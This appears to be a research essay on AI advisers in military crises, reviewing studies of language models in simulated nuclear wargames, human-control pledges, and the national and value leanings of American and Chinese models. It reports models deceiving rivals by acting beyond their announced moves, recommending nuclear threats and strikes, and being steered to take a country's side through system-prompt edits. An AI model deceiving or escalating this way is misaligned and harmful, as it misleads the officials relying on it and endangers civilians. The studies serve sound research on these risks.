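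Crises also involve more secrecy than forecasting contests, where the answers become public and forecasters work mostly from public information. In a crisis, the most important facts are usually the ones a rival is hiding, such as how much it would sacrifice for a province. This is the private information that makes bargaining fail. A government can give its system secret intelligence, as the analyst did in the case of the Chinese ship. Nobody has published a test of whether AI forecasts better than professionals when using such intelligence, which is often fragmentary and sometimes false.

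Rivals also try to deceive each other, a problem that forecasters predicting an election on Metaculus don't face. A state may move troops to look stronger than it is, or plant documents for spies to find. The American double agents of the 1980s show how easily such material can have unintended effects. AI may be good at spotting deception by comparing thousands of sources, but it also gives the deceiver a new target. A rival that knows how a system interprets satellite images can arrange what appears in them.

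A forecast of war can help cause the war it predicts. If state A's AI system predicts that state B will probably attack, A may mobilise. B sees the mobilisation, fears an attack and strikes first. The forecast was correct, but A would have been safer without it. To advise well, a system would have to estimate how B would react to each of A's possible responses, which is harder than predicting what will happen and much harder to score.

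AI advice is therefore most likely to improve decisions in slow disputes where most facts are public. Its value is least proven in a fast crisis over a hidden fact, when officials also have the least time to check the advice.

### What promises of human control leave out

Governments have mostly responded to these dangers by promising that people will stay in charge. The United States and China made such a promise about nuclear weapons in 2024, and Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI more broadly when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026.

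The two governments described the result differently. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026) notes in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

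The promise would not have prevented the near-miss with the Chinese ship, even if both governments had written it down and kept to it. Humans were involved in every decision. They asked the chatbot the question, sent out the report and ordered the aircraft into the air, but until the last moment none of them knew that the central claim was false. The Pentagon's principles already required its AI to be traceable and its staff to use appropriate judgement.

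A promise of human involvement covers the moment of decision, but AI may already have shaped what the decision-maker believes. It may have chosen which of ten thousand intercepts an analyst reads, summarised them, and drafted the options. A president who freely chooses among three options has much less control over the information behind that choice. The promise sets no minimum time for the decision and does not require that the person be able to see the original evidence. It also binds only the states that make it, and Russia was not a party to the talks between Trump and Xi.

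More specific rules would cover some of these gaps. A government could require every intelligence report to mark which claims came from AI, and require someone who has not seen the AI's conclusion to examine the original evidence before any use of force. In the case of the ship, that would have meant reading the manifest. Armed forces would resist the delay for threats that arrive in minutes, but a cargo ship takes days to cross an ocean, which leaves time for the check.

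The two countries could also ask each other. Axios reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that after an earlier summit that month, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. An American official could have used such a channel to ask what the ship was carrying. China would have denied that the cargo was nuclear equipment whether or not it was, so its denial alone would have settled little. But it could have offered an inspection in a neutral port, as it eventually did with the *Yinhe*.

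Neither country could easily check whether the other's intelligence agencies were following such rules. But this is less of an obstacle than it is for most arms control, because a state gives up little by checking its evidence before using force. The checks protect it from fighting a war over its own mistake, even if its rival is careless.

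## Do AI models escalate or show restraint in simulated crises?

An AI adviser could get every fact right and still recommend force too readily. Governments rarely publish what their systems recommend, so researchers have tested language models in simulated crises.

Two studies from 2024 started most of this research. In each simulation, Rivera and colleagues had a single model play all eight countries in an imaginary world for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models in the study escalated early on and that none had calmed the situation by the end. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained with human ratings of its answers, was the most aggressive. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis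 between the United States and China. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and that the models' choices shifted when details of the scenario changed.

### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against each other. Each model led one of two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had more nuclear weapons and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

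On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move and announced what it intended to do. It then chose its actual action without seeing the rival's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional attacks, to a nuclear strike on the rival's capital and cities. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. Nuclear moves carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that made the action more severe than the model intended. The rival saw the action but did not know it was an accident.

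Because announcements and actions were separate, Payne could measure deception. Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time when its actions were mild. As its actions became more severe, it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. Its rivals had this in their record of recent turns but did not adjust. GPT-5.2's actions matched its announcements about as often as Claude's did overall, but when they didn't match, it tended to do less than it had threatened. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time.

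In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side crossed what Payne counts as the threshold of nuclear use, and in 76 per cent at least one threatened the other's cities. Nuclear moves, most of which were warnings or threats, seldom worked. Rivals stepped down after only 25 per cent of them. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game in which Payne had told the models that whoever struck first would probably survive. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme and an accident escalated it to all-out war.

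### What deadlines changed

Some games could run for up to 40 turns. Others had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. Claude won all six of its games against other models without a deadline, but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight games with one.

These numbers are small. If deadlines made no difference, chance alone would produce a change as large as either of these about 6 per cent of the time. The change in GPT-5.2's play is more convincing. It crossed the threshold of nuclear use in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. The game it played against itself counts as two appearances.

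A losing side has reason to hold back as long as it may still recover. For example, if it has a 40 per cent chance of recovering by waiting and a 30 per cent chance of winning by using a nuclear weapon, it does better to wait. On the last turn, waiting means certain defeat, so using the weapon becomes the better choice. GPT-5.2 gave this reason on the final turn of a contest over mineral deposits, writing that "there is no future turn to recover". It used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. In another game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won outright.

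Real leaders also face deadlines, such as the 48 hours Austria-Hungary gave Serbia in July 1914. But a president who used a nuclear weapon in the last hour of an ultimatum could expect retaliation in the next hour, whereas Payne's games stopped before anyone could retaliate.

Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories that came with them. One game with a deadline was about an imminent first strike. In another, defeat meant the end of the nation, and Payne told the models that "all options must be considered". The games without deadlines were about alliances and shifts in power. To isolate the effect of a deadline, someone would have to run the same story with and without one.

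### Believable threats and missing concessions

Payne reports that conflict could speed up when two states believe each other's threats, although deterrence theory suggests that neither would then attack. When Claude played a copy of itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, yet they reached nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and the game ended after seven. The game's rules partly explain this, because a side gained territory by choosing the more severe action. If it believed its rival's threat, it had a reason to go further than the rival had threatened.

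The evidence for this is thin. Two copies of GPT-5.2 believed each other just as much and played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. Two copies of Gemini, which did not trust each other, made nuclear moves on the first turn. Credibility seems to have strengthened the effect of each side's reputation. A reputation for carrying out threats sped up the conflict between the two Claudes, while one for restraint helped keep the two copies of GPT-5.2 from escalating. The models could also go back on anything they announced, so these games did not test commitment races, in which neither side can back out.

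Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in about 650 decisions. The mildest action any model took was to return to its pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming". He suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

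The rules offer a simpler explanation. A side that conceded widened the gap in severity between its actions and its opponent's, so it lost territory and gained nothing in return. Payne had also told the models in several scenarios that backing down would cost them their allies or invite new challengers. In Fearon's model, states can settle because fighting destroys things they value, but in Payne's games territory decided the winner, and one side's gain was the other's loss. The models could make public statements, but they could not agree on a division that would end the game. There were hardly any settlements that both sides would have preferred to fighting, so we learn little about whether the models would accept a reasonable deal.

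### Eight models and 151 scenarios

Jensen and colleagues, who work at CSIS and at Scale AI, the company behind Defence Llama, used single questions instead of games. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control, other states' nuclear programmes, and whether to build nuclear weapons. Each question asked a model to recommend a course of action to a real state, such as Pakistan or France. The researchers produced 9,514 prompts by changing the state and adding sentences to the scenarios. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

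In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The two nuclear options together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers, and Claude never did. Gemini recommended it most often, at 1.9 per cent, but also chose no escalation more often than any other model, at 58 per cent.

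The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five of a model's answers matched for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of prompts, the same model gave nuclear advice in some answers and non-nuclear advice in others. Jensen and colleagues calculate that 78 per cent of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came from these prompts, so inconsistency accounts for much of its apparent aggression.

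If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one out of five answers, an official who asks once has an 80 per cent chance of missing that recommendation. Asking five times gives a 67 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and the official can then treat the disagreement between answers as a warning that the advice is unreliable.

A model's behaviour in a crisis was also a poor predictor of its answers to other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. GLM and Gemini declined about 70 per cent of the time. Every model advised against building nuclear weapons in almost all of its answers.

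A small follow-up test bears on the lack of concessions in Payne's games, because it found that models do offer compromises when the format allows it. The researchers repeated some of the questions and let the models reject all the options and propose something else. On arms control, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

### Is there a nuclear taboo?

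Many scholars believe that a nuclear taboo, a moral norm against using nuclear weapons, has helped prevent their use since 1945. Payne concludes that the taboo did little to restrain the models he tested. Jensen and colleagues find that the models they tested almost always avoided nuclear use, which they consider consistent with the taboo. The two studies disagree less than these conclusions suggest.

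Part of the difference comes from counting games in one study and single answers in the other. An average game in Payne's tournament involved about 31 decisions. If a model had an independent 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon at each decision, 47 per cent of games would include at least one use. A 9 per cent chance would produce Payne's figure of 95 per cent. One of his appendices counts 28 moves at or above the threshold of nuclear use after which the rival had another turn. Even if both sides had also crossed the threshold on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 moves, or about 11 per cent of all decisions.

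Payne's count also combines nuclear threats with nuclear use. It includes every action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, but two of the actions ranked above that strike are threats to destroy cities. Claude chose one of them in a game against itself because it would apply the most pressure "while staying below actual nuclear use". The two studies agree much more closely about threats, which models made readily in both.

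The remaining difference probably reflects what the models had to gain. The benchmark had no score and no rival to exploit restraint, so a model lost nothing by advising against a nuclear strike. Its answers could therefore reflect either a taboo or ordinary caution. A taboo should hold even when breaking it would bring an advantage, and in Payne's games it often did not hold. GPT-5.2 still kept some limits, insisting on military targets even in its most extreme choices, while Gemini openly threatened to attack population centres.

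The human taboo against using nuclear weapons has not had a much harder test. Payne points out that we have only about 80 years of experience with these weapons and can study only the crises that ended without their use.

### Where the escalation comes from

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a crisis without first giving the models goals. Both are analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The models played Red and Blue, two nuclear states with a long-standing border dispute, and could write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They demonstrated nuclear weapons but found ways to avoid war. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the models still avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. The models used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson gave Red the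 explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

They suggest that escalation comes from the goals a game sets rather than from the models. But they ran each version only a few times, and their setup differed from Payne's in both its goals and its use of free-form moves. They propose running one model in one scenario a few hundred times, changing one of these features at a time. These runs would cost little, and we would learn more from them than from another tournament.

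*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes models' failure to de-escalate to the texts they are trained on. Books on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve far more than how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. They keep their doubts private, so a model trained on public texts would learn only about the threats.

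*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) helps to separate these explanations. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country, Alpha, on the last move of a board game against Beta, which had no nuclear weapons. The first nine rounds were fixed in advance. Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expected them to win, that a nuclear launch would win at once, and that Beta could not retaliate. The instructions never mentioned civilians or ethics. GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, even when Alpha was far ahead and would have won anyway.

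Since three of the studies used GPT-5.2, we can compare how the same model behaved in different settings.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 faced | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | A long game with no deadline | Crossed the threshold in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne | A game with a deadline | Crossed the threshold in 8 of 8 appearances |
| Jensen and colleagues | A single question with no score | Under 2 per cent of answers |
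| Touchent | A final move that wins without retaliation | 93 to 100 per cent of answers |

This strongly supports League and Dawson's view that goals and rules matter. Urgent language alone doesn't easily explain the results. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear options only 4.2 percentage points more often.

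But the rules don't explain every difference between models. When Alpha and Beta were level in Touchent's English version, GPT-5.2 launched every time and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The training texts that Panda and Reddie blame probably can't explain this either, since developers train their models on many of the same texts. Later training may matter more. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 less likely to escalate, but that a deadline overrode this effect. This would fit the result for GPT-4-Base, which had no such training and escalated most. Developers don't publish enough about their training methods for outsiders to check.

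Governments choose the goals they give their AI advisers. An official who asks a model how to win a border dispute might get very different advice from one who asks the same model how to settle it without war. The person who writes the instruction may therefore influence the advice as much as the model's developers do.

### Reasoning in Japanese

Touchent mainly tested whether the language of the instructions changed the decision. With Alpha far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and never in Japanese. When the two sides were level, its rate fell from 93 per cent in English to 17 per cent in Japanese. When Alpha was losing badly, Sonnet launched almost as often in Japanese as in English, but the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 90 to 43 per cent. Gemini Pro 3.1 was more restrained in Japanese only when Alpha was far ahead. Claude Haiku 4.5 launched in at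 most a third of English runs and never in Japanese. The other five models launched in most runs in either language.

The language in which a model reasoned mattered more than the language of its instructions. When Touchent gave Sonnet English instructions and told it to reason in English, it launched in 93 per cent of runs. It launched in 37 per cent with English instructions and Japanese reasoning, and in 80 per cent with Japanese instructions and English reasoning. Simply telling the model to reason in English had raised its rate from 40 to 93 per cent.

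In Japanese, Sonnet often brought up moral costs and civilian deaths, although the instructions did not mention them. In English, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used such words and 11 of the 17 where it did not. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts link nuclear weapons with their victims more closely than English ones do. Japanese has a prefix for things the atomic bombs irradiated, which people apply to survivors, trees and pianos. Touchent's guess is plausible, but the models hardly ever mentioned Hiroshima. A Claude model translated the instructions, which might also have affected the results, except in the test that used the same English instructions throughout.

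Models were sometimes less cautious in other languages than in English. With Alpha far ahead, switching from English to French reduced Sonnet's rate from 40 per cent to zero but raised Gemini Pro's from 53 to 100 per cent. The study did not cover Russian, Chinese, Hindi, Urdu, Korean or Hebrew, and Jensen and colleagues used only English. Rival governments using the same model might therefore get different advice if their officials work in different languages, and tests in English might not reveal the difference.

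### Advising North Korea or the United States

Models also gave different advice to different states in identical situations. Across the benchmark, the eight models chose nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 20 per cent for Pakistan, the next highest, and about 10 per cent for the United States, the lowest. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often for North Korea, while Claude chose them more often for France and Pakistan.

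Some of these differences may be sensible, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use because it fears defeat in a conventional war, while China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. In a small sample of longer answers, a quarter of those written for China mentioned that promise. Jensen and colleagues are right not to call the differences bias, because that would require knowing the correct advice.

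The ranking may not be stable, either. Elbaum and Panter describe an earlier study by Jensen and others in which seven older models were most aggressive when they represented the United States or Britain.

These differences matter most if officials use a model to predict a rival. An American analyst who asked one of these models to play North Korea would see nuclear threats about three times as often as if it played the United States. If North Korea's real leaders were more cautious than the model, the analyst might recommend a dangerous response to a threat they would not have made.

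### Asking for restraint

Escalation may be quite easy to reduce. Elbaum and Panter repeated the 2024 game with eight countries, using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They first lowered its temperature, which controls how random its answers are, from 1 to almost zero. This cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent, from 6.37 to 3.33. At the original temperature, instructing the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate before acting cut the score by 57 per cent, and the model stopped using nuclear weapons. A 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 per cent.

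Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence is too limited to support that conclusion, because it comes from one small model and ten runs of each version. They also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 showed restraint and lost every game it played against another model. A government that kept losing disputes would soon remove an instruction to de-escalate and could just as easily ask for a more aggressive adviser.

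Lowering the temperature makes a model give its most likely answer more consistently, even when that answer is unwise. In the benchmark, which used the same temperature for every model, Gemini was the most consistent in the escalation scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

### How people would have chosen

To call a model aggressive, we need to know what people would have done in its place. The studies by Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues had no human players. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial comparison. Groups of MBA students had played four simulations, on the Middle East, the Arctic, a dispute over Taiwan and an American wildfire. Each group chose economic, security and political actions for one country or organisation. The researchers gave six models the same background material and options.

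The models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time in the first round, and between 16 and 33 per cent in the second. Both groups chose more severe actions in the second round, with the students somewhere in the middle of the range. The models most often justified their choices as ways to keep the situation stable or avoid escalation, even as they became more severe. A minister who read only a model's reasons might think its advice was more peaceful than it was.

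The students were not experienced officials, and they discussed the first round's results before choosing again. Each model instead made every actor's choices for both rounds in a single answer, so it had no rival to respond to. This difference may explain part of the fall in agreement. Still, the study gives no sign that models are much more aggressive than people when nuclear weapons are not an option.

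People may also take more risks in games than they would in life. League and Dawson note that human players are strongly biased towards action, since people join wargames to do something. Even with a good human baseline, we would not know how people or models would behave if real cities were at stake.

Models may also be responding to the fact that they are playing a game. Several of the models Touchent tested, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game. The high launch rates therefore show how models play a game in which nuclear weapons are the way to win. Models may also repeat history instead of thinking about the situation in front of them. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 no matter what had happened earlier in the game.

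Developers have also released more capable models since these studies. Better reasoning might help a model predict when a threat would backfire, or it might help the model pursue a badly chosen goal more effectively. GPT-5.2 played far more aggressively in some settings than in others, so we could not tell from one test of a new model which effect to expect.

### From commanding to advising

The models were in command in Payne's games, but AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that states will not hand nuclear decisions to machines, partly because enemies could manipulate the data the machines rely on. It also argues that AI may already make people more likely to choose war. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of nuclear use. Israel and North Korea have not, and North Korea is the state for which the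 models recommended nuclear options most often.

A human decision-maker would reject much of a model's bad advice, but accepting even a small share of it could matter over a long crisis. If a model recommended a nuclear threat one time in five and the leader rejected 95 per cent of those recommendations, each decision would carry a 1 per cent chance of a threat. Over 30 independent decisions, the chance of at least one threat would be 26 per cent. Real decisions influence each other, so this is only a rough guide. Jensen and colleagues also worry that AI advisers that suggest nuclear threats so readily could make such threats seem normal.

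How much advice people would filter out depends on who they are. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, the aircraft identification test that Horowitz and Kahn had used with the public. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 people of similar age and education. After receiving advice, the cadets changed their answers about 40 per cent less often than the comparison group did. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, but whether the adviser was a person or an AI system made little difference.

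Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the cadets' better judgement. But the cadets also got 77 per cent correct in practice, compared with 52 per cent for the public, so they had less reason to change their minds. They took the test in 2025, three years after the public did, and by then people knew more about AI. Telling one aircraft from another is also much simpler than deciding how to answer an ultimatum. CSIS has come closer to studying that kind of decision by running crisis games with players who have at least ten years of national security experience.

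People can also reject good advice, so an AI adviser that recommended restraint in a crisis would help only if the people in charge were willing to listen. In 1988 the combat system on the American warship *Vincennes* correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner, according to Kahn and colleagues. The crew, under extreme stress, decided that it was hostile and shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board.

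## Whose values do AI models carry?

Researchers who have compared American and Chinese models mostly find that a model doesn't reflect the values of the country where it was built, so a government that wants an AI adviser to share its nation's values may be wrong to assume that a model built at home will do so. But they have also found that whoever controls a model can change which side it takes, sometimes with a single sentence.

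### Chinese models with American answers

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two surveys of moral values to ten Chinese and ten American models. The first, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, asks people how well 36 statements describe them, such as one about teaching children to be loyal to their country. The second was a set of 19 questions from the World Values Survey on whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are ever justifiable. Each model answered 20 times in English and 20 times in Chinese. The researchers compared its average answers with those of people from China or the United States, 1,032 for the questionnaire and 5,165 for the World Values Survey.

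Similarity scores between a model and a person run from −1 to 1, where 1 means the two gave the questions the same relative ratings and 0 means their ratings were unrelated. On both surveys, the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey, their average similarity to Americans was 0.30 higher, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. On the moral questionnaire, the main comparison showed no effect of a model's origin.

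A few topics account for much of the gap. Chinese respondents thought homosexuality and casual sex less justifiable, and corporal punishment more justifiable, than the Americans and the models did. They also gave much less weight to protecting others from harm. These are averages, though, and people within each country differ a great deal. On the moral questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese respondents' answers.

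Haslett and his co-authors can only guess why rival countries' models are so alike, because companies don't disclose their training data. About half the text on the internet is in English, and every developer wants as much text as possible, so rival models may learn from much of the same text. Some developers may also train their models on the output of rival models, which is called distillation. OpenAI has alleged that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models. American and Chinese companies also both train their models to be helpful and harmless, which may push them towards the American emphasis on avoiding harm. Shared text and distillation could make rival models alike in much more than their morals, including the mistakes they make in a crisis.

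But the study covers mostly private morality. The World Values Survey also asks about security and political systems, but Haslett and his co-authors left those questions out because some had no Chinese answers. A Chinese citizen can approve of divorce and still support China's claim to Taiwan, and a model's answers might combine the same views.

### Whose account of history?

Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, collected 109 events from conflicts involving the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union, such as the First Opium War and the Korean War. For each event they wrote a neutral description and two statements, each giving one country's view. A model could choose either statement, call both equally correct, or call both wrong. They tested two American models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, as well as the Chinese Qwen2.5 and the Russian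 GigaChat-Max.

In disputes between the United States and China, GPT-4o mini chose the American account in 81 per cent of its answers, and the Russian model did so in 71 per cent. The Russian model also sided with the United States against the Soviet Union 64 per cent of the time. Qwen, a Chinese model, chose the American account in 31 per cent of answers and the Chinese one in 21 per cent. For Llama, which is American like GPT-4o mini, the figures were 29 and 24 per cent. Qwen and Llama most often answered that the accounts were equally correct, so Llama's answers were closer to Qwen's than to GPT-4o mini's.

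This is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem. The researchers did not rate the accuracy of the statements, so a model that preferred one country's account of an event may have chosen the more accurate one. Language models helped write some of the statements. The comparison between the United States and China rests on only 14 events, and small changes to the question altered the results. When the researchers labelled each statement with the country whose view it gave, GigaChat chose the American account in only 14 per cent of answers and called both accounts equally correct in 62 per cent.

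### Whom will a model help?

Surveys are good at showing a model's defaults, which it falls back on when its instructions don't settle a question. An AI adviser will often face such questions. But surveys are much less informative about how a model will act. The models in the values surveys answered each question with a single number, and their answers had no consequences. A model might rate loyalty to one's country low and still write a stirring patriotic speech for a minister who asked for one. A model's stated reasons can mislead too, as they did in the simulations that MBA students had also played.

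*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing conduct by measuring whether models help when asked. Some requests came from people who wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone, make someone else lose power, or take someone else's power for themselves. The settings ranged from ordinary work to government and diplomacy, and no request mentioned an illegal method. Other requests, such as one asking how a type of scam works, shifted no power, but a model might still refuse them. The researchers sent the requests to 12 American and 12 Chinese models and collected 495,936 responses.

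When the requests named no nationality, the models refused 3 per cent of those in which nobody lost power, 15 per cent of those that only reduced someone else's power, and 24 per cent of those that took power from someone for the user. Refusal rates rose in this order for all 24 models. The models refused 41 per cent of requests to take power from a whole society, compared with 14 per cent of requests to take it from an individual.

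The researchers then told each model that the user came from one country and the person or group losing power from another, and swapped the two countries. American and Chinese models did not each favour their own country when asked to help take power from the other side. When a request would only reduce someone's power, models from both countries were slightly readier to help a user on China's side against someone on America's than the reverse. They were also slightly readier to help Americans gain power when nobody else lost any. Neither leaning appeared in requests that shifted no power.

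The effects were small, with refusal rates for the two sides differing by at most 1.7 percentage points. The countries aligned with China are also poorer and less democratic on average than those aligned with the United States, so differences in wealth or power, rather than alignment, may explain the results. The study is still the best evidence that a model's behavior doesn't simply follow its developer's nationality, because it covered many models and asked them to perform tasks.

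PowerBench counts refusals but doesn't measure the quality of the help, so a model that agreed to help both sides but worked carelessly for one of them would look neutral. Martorell and his co-authors also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which a ministry would probably leave on.

### When a model does take its maker's side

Some models seem to favour their makers' countries when judging disputes. Developers first pre-train a base model on a vast amount of text, then post-train it to respond to people. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of seven models, four Chinese, two American and one French.

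Bladon and Bent used 79 scenarios in which two countries clash. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and the other country shoots it down, killing the crew. The first country blames a navigation error, and the second says the intrusion was deliberate. They asked the model which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' names and roles, so that a tendency to blame intruders or choose the first answer would not look like bias toward either country.

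The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was roughly neutral towards China. After post-training, the odds were about 18 to 1 that it would side with China. It even favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, over one called Bretherland. In six of the seven models, post-training shifted answers in favour of the developer's country or region.

This result is suggestive but far from conclusive. If post-training had moved each model in a random direction, at least six of the seven would have moved the same way relative to their makers about one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and the model from the Chinese company 01.AI moved slightly the other way. All seven models were small, and their leanings changed after they wrote a sentence or two of reasoning. Qwen's odds in favour of China fell to about 2 to 1, while GLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu,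 went from roughly even to about 12 to 1 against China.

Three of these studies tested versions of Qwen 2.5 and found different leanings. The largest version's answers to moral surveys resembled those of Americans, and it chose the American account of history slightly more often than the Chinese one, while a much smaller version sided strongly with China in disputes between states. A government can't infer one kind of leaning from another, so it would have to test each version of its adviser on the kind of decision it will face. Even then, the advice may depend on which state the model is advising, as the crisis simulations showed.

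### How a controller can change a model's side

A controller can try to change a model's values at every stage, starting with the text it learns from. Changing the text is probably the hardest way. A developer that left out English text would have much less to train on, and choosing national text may not be enough. Bladon and Bent report that Qwen's base version learned mainly from Chinese text but was still neutral in their test. They note that base models may have leanings that a multiple-choice question doesn't reveal.

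Post-training takes far less text and computing power than pre-training, but in Qwen's case it had a much larger effect. We don't know whether Alibaba intended the result. Developers use post-training mainly to make models useful and safe, and a national leaning could be a side effect. They disclose too little about their methods for Bladon and Bent to tell which part of the process produced the leaning.

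Some developers also write a constitution, a document that describes how a model should behave and guides its training. Martorell and colleagues note that under the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, its models should not help to concentrate power illegitimately. States that wanted to share a system could write such a document together. But none of these studies compared a model trained on a constitution with the same model trained without one. All 24 models in PowerBench refused requests to help take power from others more often than the other requests that shifted power, so this reluctance doesn't depend on any one company's document.

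The easiest method is to instruct the model. Salnikov and colleagues repeated their history test twice, first asking the models to be unbiased and then telling them to answer as Chinese patriots. The table shows how often each model then chose China's account of a dispute with the United States.

| Model | No extra instruction | "Be unbiased" | "Chinese patriot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o mini (US)** | 19% | 17% | 95% |
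| **Llama 4 Maverick (US)** | 24% | 21% | 93% |
| **Qwen2.5 (China)** | 21% | 17% | 93% |
| **GigaChat-Max (Russia)** | 14% | 14% | 100% |

Models predictably gave the Chinese view when instructed to, but in a national system, a minister may never see the instruction. Anyone who could edit the system prompt could make an American model advocate for China, or a Chinese model advocate for the United States, without retraining it.

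A gentler instruction had less effect. When Haslett and colleagues told models only that they were from China or the United States, the models' similarity to people from that country on the World Values Survey rose by about 0.04. Asking the questions in that country's language had about the same effect. Both increases were much smaller than the gap of 0.30.

Instructions also seem much better at making a model partisan than at making it neutral. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, its odds of calling China's conduct the more justified fell from about 22:1 to about 4:1. That is a large change, but an adviser with that leaning would still be a poor judge of a dispute involving China.

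A new leader could use such instructions to give a foreign or neutral model his own view of the world, but his successor could remove them just as quickly.

### What China and the United States require

Both governments have made rules about the values of AI models. Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". Haslett and colleagues conclude that Chinese models tend to reinforce American values despite this, but their surveys may have missed the rule's main effects. A developer could comply by making its model refuse to discuss sensitive subjects, or repeat the official position on them, without changing its answers about divorce. Bladon and Bent also left Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong out of their scenarios, and these are the subjects on which they expect Chinese developers' preferences to be strongest.

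The American rule appears to be the opposite. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. In December 2025 the White House budget office gave agencies until March 2026 to make their buying rules comply.

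Someone still has to decide what counts as neutral. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its leading example of an ideology that distorts AI, and a different administration might have chosen another. The order covers only AI that the government buys, but a company that wants federal contracts may not want to maintain a separate model for its other customers.

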